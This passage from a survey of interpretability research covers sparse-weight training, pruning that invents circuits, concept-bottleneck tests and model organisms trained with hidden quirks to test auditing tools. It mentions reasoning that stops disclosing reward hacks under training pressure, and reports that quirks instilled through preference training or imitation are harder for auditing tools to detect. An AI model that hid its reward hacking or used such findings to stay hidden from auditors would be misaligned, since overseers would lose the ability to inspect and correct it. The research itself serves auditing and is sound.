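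Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. They also got it to treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Both effects occurred in the whole model, so they don't depend on whether pruning found the right circuit. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same average, but they could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

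Even this circuit is more complicated than its diagram. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### The price of sparsity

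With the total number of weights held constant, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, because there are more possible places for those connections. This recovers some of the lost capability, but so far only at a small scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

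They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Under the scaling rule used earlier, cutting compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 raises the loss by about 26% to 41%.

Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but much of the loss comes from the hardware. The fastest units on modern chips multiply whole blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them no work. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose units, which can skip zeros. Training also has to compute updates for the weights that are set to zero, since any of them might become large enough to return. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 instead, and use them to learn which circuits to look for in larger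 models.

### When pruning invents a circuit

A pruning method that searches for small circuits can find one that the model doesn't use. In February 2026 Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained sparse models on simple stories and tested whether this happened. The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On two tasks, circuits in the sparse models had fewer nodes than those in a dense model, and on a third task some of them did. Drori counted nodes, so this advantage doesn't come from how edges are counted.

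Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The prompts would normally be followed by "he" or "she", but the correct answer was redefined as "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Computing this would not help a model predict the text of stories, which is what it was trained to do. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task.

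By choosing which nodes to remove, a search can find a circuit that accepts an answer the full model rejects. For example, four nodes might add +4, −4, +2 and −3 to the score of an answer, for a total of −1, so the full model rejects it. If the search keeps only the node that adds +2, the remaining circuit accepts it. Layer normalisation helps because its rescaling amplifies the small signal left after pruning. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger.

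The circuits for sensible tasks also had faults. In the full model, one attention head attended back to the name to choose the pronoun, but in the pruned model it attended equally to every word. The pruned model could still do the task because its remaining nodes responded only to names. Some nodes also had different functions in the two models. One detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

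These differences affect predictions on new inputs. For prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", a circuit can output "him" because Leo is male or because Mia is female. Both rules work if the two people always have different genders, as they did in the examples used for pruning. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Someone who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the model almost always fails on such prompts.

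Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that their circuits don't fully meet a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*. Under that standard, a node treated as irrelevant should be able to take any value it normally takes without spoiling the result. They argued that freezing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unnatural activations should usually harm performance. That is reasonable for a circuit chosen at random, but the nonsense task shows that a search can find circuits that freezing does make look better than they are.

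Drori set unwanted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, just choosing a pronoun would have required about 100 nodes. Drori later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. A researcher who had seen similar problems in other work suggested removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination.

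Drori says these are faults in pruning and don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. The bracket predictions still hold, since they came true in the whole model. The sixteenfold comparison is less secure. It may partly reflect how easily pruning can extract a working circuit from each kind of model, so it needs to be repeated with a more faithful method. Image models give a similar reason for caution. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

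### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning altogether by asking when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. A function might return "true" whenever the previous token is a quotation mark. They then remove the weight everywhere except where the function f is true, and measure

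recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f is true − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where f is true leaves a rise of 0.002, the recovery is 0.8. They also calculate the recovery when the weight is restored only where f is false. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and f is true in at most half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "always".

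These are the shares of nonzero weights with a description that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and a training corpus. The gap between them widens from less than twofold in the first column to more than sixfold in the last. This result supports sparse training and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of circuit. But the sparse models are still far from fully understood, since at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each one failed the strictest test. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it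 does in those cases.

### Sparse activations as a cheaper alternative

In October 2026 a team led by Korznikov, who had also led the comparison of SAEs with random dictionaries, tried a different kind of sparsity. In their small transformer, trained on children's stories, only the 8 most active of each layer's 8,192 neurons pass on a signal at each token. Unlike SoLU, this sets the other neurons to exactly zero, so a later layer has no small activations to amplify.

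The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.87 on description accuracy, the score used earlier for SAE features, where guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in a dense model with the same loss scored 0.61, and neurons in a dense model of the same width scored 0.67, so the sparse model's extra width explains little of the improvement.

The dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the price here was eight times as many neurons. That is far less than the 100 to 1,000 times as much compute that weight sparsity requires, though the model is tiny and its attention layers are unrestricted. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

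loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times the width to make up for it.

The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the right word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. But Korznikov and colleagues searched for the best set of neurons separately for each prompt, setting all others to zero, so Drori's objections apply to these circuits too.

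The model is more useful for testing other tools, because their results can be checked against its neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer and gave it the correct dictionary size and number of active features. On average, the closest SAE feature to a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. The average was 0.71 for a *transcoder*, which predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than from the output itself. This comparison assumes that the neurons are the right units, which their high description scores make plausible.

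### Getting back to the dense model

A company that already uses a dense model needs an explanation of that model. *Bridges*, maps between two networks' activations, are one way to get that explanation from a sparse model. Gao and colleagues keep the dense model fixed and train a sparse model with the same number of layers beside it. At each step between layers, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse.

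Besides predicting text, the sparse model has to match the dense model's activations through these maps. It also has to work in hybrids, where the early layers come from one model, a bridge translates their output, and the later layers come from the other model. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's. Eight steps would allow 256 ways of mixing the two models, but training covers only those with a single switch.

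To test the result, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These edits suggest that the dense model has a matching variable, but they don't show that it computes or uses the variable the way the sparse model does. The sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the fixed dense model, expressed in unusually detailed terms. As with other post-hoc explanations, a different one might fit equally well. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models only on important topics, such as deception or refusals.

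*Sparse weight decomposition* does without a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, chosen to solve

minimise over A, B: average of ‖hW − hAB‖², subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

where h is an activation vector from ordinary text. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit that reads 30 inputs and writes to 30 outputs needs 60 entries in A and B, but accounts for 900 entries in W. A matrix can therefore look dense even if it consists of simple parts.

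Yan and colleagues report that their method matched transcoders' accuracy on new text with less than 1% of the training data. Its circuits also needed fewer edges to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity, in models of up to 27 billion weights. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and kept the top ones. Ranking is less likely to produce invented circuits than a search that optimises the whole set, though a circuit can still work differently once the other units are frozen.

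This is a strong alternative to sparse training for anyone who has to explain an existing model. But in the main comparisons, Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors built up, so they fine-tuned the remaining entries to predict text rather than to match GPT-2. The result is therefore partly a new model. Even when a unit has few edges, a person may not be able to say what it means.

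### Were ordinary neurons readable all along?

All of this work assumes that ordinary training produces tangled networks. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who helped make the original case for superposition, now thinks the field misread the evidence. His October 2026 essay begins with InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

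If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, smaller versions should have been harder to read. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely readable. Smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is his essay's most direct evidence against superposition, although it concerns an image classifier and relies on his own judgement of what counts as readable.

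Cammarata also reinterprets the famous examples. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary until he noticed that both contain a V shape. In another case, a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons, supposedly so later neurons could recover it, but he now says no later neuron uses that combination.

He thinks that most neurons with several meanings in language models started with one meaning and developed the others from it. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the first and last meanings were paired at random.

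Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge using these descriptions could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

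A loss increase of 2.9% is small but not negligible, since under the scaling rule used earlier it is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. Random text is also an easy comparison, because passages that activate a "Colorado" neuron are simple to tell apart from passages about anything else. A better test measures how much of a neuron's effect a description can reproduce. When the judge simulated a removed neuron's strong activations token by token, it repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired.

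In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow a computation with 286,000 parts, even if every part is accurately labelled. That total covers everything the model needs to predict the token, though, and a single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

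The same post suggests that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens as when the router did. The test didn't include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends less on the token.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers doubt the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the larger picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Cammarata agrees that he hasn't offered a full solution and that it is unclear how much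 combinations of neurons matter.

The sparse models provide some evidence against his view, since the neurons in the dense story models were much harder to describe. But those models were tiny, and the descriptions came from a simple automated method rather than agents running experiments, so the two results may not conflict. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once supports his view.

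Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way for both sides to be partly right. She expects networks to store overlapping features in the residual stream, where many layers share limited space, but not in the neurons, where interference would do too much damage. If so, researchers could read a dense model's neurons directly but would still struggle to trace the connections between them, because these run through the residual stream. Those connections are the part of the network that weight-sparse training untangles most directly.

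## Testing whether a trained-in explanation is informative

Concept layers, penalties and sparse training can all give an explanation a high score by changing the network it describes. People call such explanations self-fulfilling. They use the term for three situations, and the explanation is false in only one of them.

### Three meanings of "self-fulfilling"

In the simplest case, training changes the network so that the explanation becomes true. A network trained to output 3a does compute 3a. Similarly, if a lender wants credit decisions to depend only on income and debts, it can train a model to follow that rule. The rule then describes the model accurately, even though it was also the specification for training, and an applicant who asks why the lender refused a loan gets the real reason.

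But the lender can't cite this model as evidence that an unconstrained one would also rely on income and debts. Similarly, the network that outputs 3a isn't evidence about whether an ordinary network would use b. Learning how networks ordinarily solve the task requires studying one that wasn't trained to match the explanation.

Sometimes the design guarantees the score, whatever the network learns. For example, removing the residual from Steerling-8B would have fixed its concept contribution at 1.0. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a bird classifier's accuracy bypasses its concept scores. They note that one of their models gets a perfect zero because it can only predict from those scores. The explanation may still be true in such cases, but the result is not evidence for it.

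Finally, an explanation can score high and still be false. Examples include the slot labelled "a" that holds a + b/3, and written reasoning that stops mentioning reward hacks under training pressure. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem in concept models to the training losses, which reward a variable for predicting its concept but don't penalise it for containing anything else. A variable that encoded the entire input could therefore still satisfy the concept loss. The paper proposes adding a penalty that shrinks when the concept alone is enough to predict the variable.

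### Five steps in order

The following procedure helps to tell these situations apart:

| Step | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the scores that training optimised or the design fixed, and discount them | Little independent evidence remains | Whether the explanation is true |
| 2. Replace the concept variables with their true values and measure the loss in performance | The network relies on something that the labels don't mention | Whether the network uses the variables at all |
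| 3. Repeat the training with a random or shuffled vocabulary | The accuracy owes little to what the concepts mean | Whether each label is right |
| 4. Predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before running them | The explanation fails outside the training data | Whether a rival explanation predicts the same |
| 5. Compare with the unconstrained model | The constraint reduced performance or changed the method | Whether two equally accurate networks work alike |

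The first step comes first because it determines how strong the evidence from the later steps is. For example, the intervention loss trains a network on true concept values, so the network should do well at step 2. A good result there is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a network without that training.

The mislabelled slot from the y = 3a + b example shows how the first three steps work. Step 1 discounts the match between the output and three times the slot, because the design fixes it. The slot equals y/3, so its correlation of 0.95 with a is the correlation between a and the target, and any accurate network of this design would have it. In step 2, inserting the true value of a into the slot raises the error from 0 to 1.

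For step 3, shuffle the values of a across the training examples, so that the label is noise, and train again. The result depends on the weight w that training gives to the squared difference between the slot and its label:

| Network | Error as trained | Error with true a inserted | Error after retraining on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label (w = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighs the label equally (w = 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
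| Follows the label strictly | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The variance of y is 10, so after the shuffle the network with w = 1 still explains 99% of it through a slot whose label is meaningless. The strict network explains none of it, because its accuracy came from a.

### Putting in the true values

Step 2 is harder to interpret in a real model because correcting a concept removes both the network's mistakes and its hidden information. When Koh and colleagues corrected the X-ray concepts, the error usually fell. This shows only that the benefit of fixing the mistakes outweighed any harm from removing hidden information.

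Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the opposite substitution. They kept each model's own concept predictions and replaced its learned classifier with the true rule that links concepts to classes. The images each showed one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and there were 36 classes. Every model used a frozen image network with a trained concept layer on top, but the concept labels came from different sources:

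| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, learned classifier | Classes right, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv3, an image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

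The learned classifiers were almost perfect in every case, so their accuracy gives no information about the concepts. Concept accuracy is also a poor guide. With the detector's labels it was 85%, yet the true rule did barely better than guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, which probably lowers concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent from any one image.

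Random labelling errors did almost no harm because they average out in training, unlike consistent errors such as marking "boat" in every picture that contains water. The labelling models learned from natural photographs but had to label plain shapes on white backgrounds, so these figures may exaggerate how badly the models do on ordinary images.

### Random words as concepts

The evidence for step 3 goes back to *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), which compared bird classifiers with different vocabularies. Classifiers using 512 random phrases of one to five English words were as accurate as those using attributes written by GPT-3. With only 64 phrases, the random vocabulary did much worse.

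Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, explain why the number of concepts matters. Suppose a frozen network describes each image with d numbers, and each of k concept scores is a random weighted sum of them. Take any linear function of the original numbers, with weights w. A linear function of the random scores can approximate it with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

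when k is less than d, and 0 once k reaches d. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the original numbers in any direction.

For 3a + b, d is 2, ‖w‖² is 10 and λ_max is 1, so the bound is 5 with one random score and 0 with two. For example, if the two scores are a + 2b and 2a − b, their sum is exactly 3a + b, regardless of what the scores are named.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng therefore limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights that the final layer gives each class. They compared their model, VLG-CBM, with an untrained concept layer and with the design from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). These are the accuracies at an NEC of 5:

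| Images and frozen network | Untrained random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit separates real concepts from random ones in most rows but not in the last, where the random layer beat the label-free design by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The frozen network in that row had probably already learned to distinguish the species, so even a few random readings of it were informative.

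Srivastava and colleagues also kept only the five largest weights for each class, which changed 0.12% of decisions for VLG-CBM and between 49% and 98% for three rival designs. Most of this result doesn't count under step 1, because VLG-CBM had only about five weights per class to begin with.

Their random baseline also failed to reveal a leak of class information, because it skipped the procedure that labels the training images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, put random words through the whole procedure. The resulting bird classifier nearly matched an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per decision. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes, so learning to detect a word assigned to one species is almost the same as learning to recognize the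 species.

When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every image instead, accuracy fell for both real and random words. Real words then gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, and only when each decision used few concepts. A random control is therefore convincing only if it goes through every stage that the real vocabulary does.

De Santis and colleagues also built a vocabulary from features that an SAE found in the ordinary network. A model using this vocabulary, with about five concepts per decision, identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 69.1% for the corrected VLG-CBM and 76.7% for the ordinary network. It clearly beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, but the advantage had mostly disappeared at ten.

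Some bottlenecks are even less sensitive to their vocabulary. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent designs multiply an image's features by one matrix to get concept scores, then multiply those scores by another to get classes. The two matrices combine into one, so with enough concepts the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. On 100 ImageNet classes, such models exceeded 85% accuracy whether their concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law.

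With a nonlinear step added to the concept layer, using irrelevant words as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Tapli and colleagues say this step forces predictions to depend on the concepts, but the result supports a weaker claim, because the model with irrelevant words was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead splits the decision into a tree of smaller ones, which limited how much accuracy random concepts could add in tests on CIFAR-10.

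Shuffling the labels is a stricter control than inventing words, since a random word may happen to describe something in the images. How the labels are shuffled matters for the birds, because every image of a species has the same concept labels. Shuffling labels between images breaks their link to both the species and the bird's appearance, while giving each species another species' whole list breaks only the link to appearance. A model that stays accurate after the second kind of shuffle is probably recognising the species and looking up its list.

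More than one vocabulary may beat the random control. When GPT-3 wrote a second list of concepts for the label-free ImageNet model, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with 71.95% for the first list. But the two models' explanations of the same decision could use different concepts and weights.

Other kinds of explanation need their own controls, such as random dictionaries for SAEs and nonsense tasks for circuits.

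### Predictions and the unconstrained model

A prediction made in advance is useful when a rival explanation implies a different result. The bracket-counting prediction for the sparse model met this condition, because a longer list would not have misled a model that truly counted brackets. We can also derive predictions from a concept label. If a score for belly colour depends on the belly, blurring the belly should lower the score more than blurring another part of the image.

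Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model, whose concept scores run from 0 to 1, by blurring parts of images. Blurring the part relevant to a concept lowered its score by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than blurring a random area. The same blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the network was using the blurred part even though the scores a user would read barely changed.

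The average result can also hide a failure. Saralajew and colleagues built another model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. On average, its scores responded strongly to blurring, but they fell by 0.755 for parts of the head and only 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model often used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts, because the head identifies the species and the species determines the labels. With labels made separately for each image, the scores for body concepts peaked in the right place 46% of the time instead of 18%.

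As with deleting inputs, part of the drop may occur because the blurred input is unfamiliar to the network, so comparing the drop with those from blurring other areas matters more than its size.

Comparing a constrained network with an ordinary one can reveal leakage as well as how much capability the constraint removes. If the vocabulary contains only "a", a network that uses nothing else cannot predict 3a + b perfectly, so matching the ordinary network's accuracy suggests leakage. Saralajew and colleagues made a similar comparison by training classifiers on the true concept values recorded for each bird image. The best classifier identified species with 37.5% accuracy, whereas popular concept models exceed 70%.

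The 37.5% is only a rough ceiling, because a single person annotated each image and made mistakes, and a network may detect degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and much of the extra information came from outside the relevant part of the image. A simple classifier identified 72% of species from the concept scores of a network that processed whole images, but only 43% when each score came from a small patch.

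### Networks trained as test cases

Researchers also build explanations into networks to test interpretability tools. They fine-tune a language model to have a known quirk, then check whether a tool can find it. Such a model, called a *model organism*, is useful because the right answer is known, but the fine-tuning may make the quirk unusually easy or hard to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They trained 61 versions of two small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four tools, including an *activation oracle*, a language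 model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Some versions were much easier to read than others with the same quirk. No training method reliably produced the easiest version to read, because the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk.

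One method of training in the quirk was more realistic than the usual fine-tuning. It added the quirk during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a stage of the model's original training in which it learns to prefer one response to another. The models trained this way were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

Versions that learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses were also hard to read. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these imitators, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. When the imitated model had learned the quirk through DPO, the figure was 5.6%, lower than the 10.8% for versions with the quirk built into the original training. Matching behaviour was therefore not enough to make two networks equally readable. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning leaves traces of its unnatural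 training text, which imitators don't acquire.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check a model organism for its quirk and also check that it keeps the base model's general abilities and produces natural text and activations. They checked 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow hidden decision rules. These scored 85.7% of the base model's level on a test of chat quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was. In one example, a model trained to answer "yes" or "no" gave no reason when asked for one.

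Retraining these models with DPO restored much of the ability they had lost. The logit lens, which turns activations into word predictions, also improved most for the models that recovered most. Zhong and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from the logit lens, but that may be partly because their models were damaged rather than because the tool is weak.

Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens found quirks more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This may not conflict with the finding that more realistic training makes quirks harder to find, because that finding came mainly from activation oracles and steering, and the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. "Realistic" also has a different meaning in each study, since Szablewski and colleagues changed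 how the quirk entered the model, while Wang and colleagues measured how much else had changed. A correlation across 19 models can't show which change made the quirks easier to read.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 keeps all of the model's new training, and setting q = 0 restores the base model. The aim is to find a value of q that preserves the quirk while doing as little damage as possible.

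A tool's score on a model organism therefore depends on both the tool and how researchers trained the model. A tool that finds a behaviour instilled by one training method may miss the same behaviour when it arises another way, and a tool that fails on a damaged model may still work on an undamaged one. A fair test needs several training methods and base models, including imitators, with the quirk equally strong in each. Researchers should also report how far each model has drifted from its base.

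Even then, the results may be too optimistic for real audits. The tools studied by Szablewski and colleagues generally worked best when they could compare a model's activations with its activations before fine-tuning. An auditor who suspects that a behaviour arose during ordinary training may have no version of the model without it to compare against.
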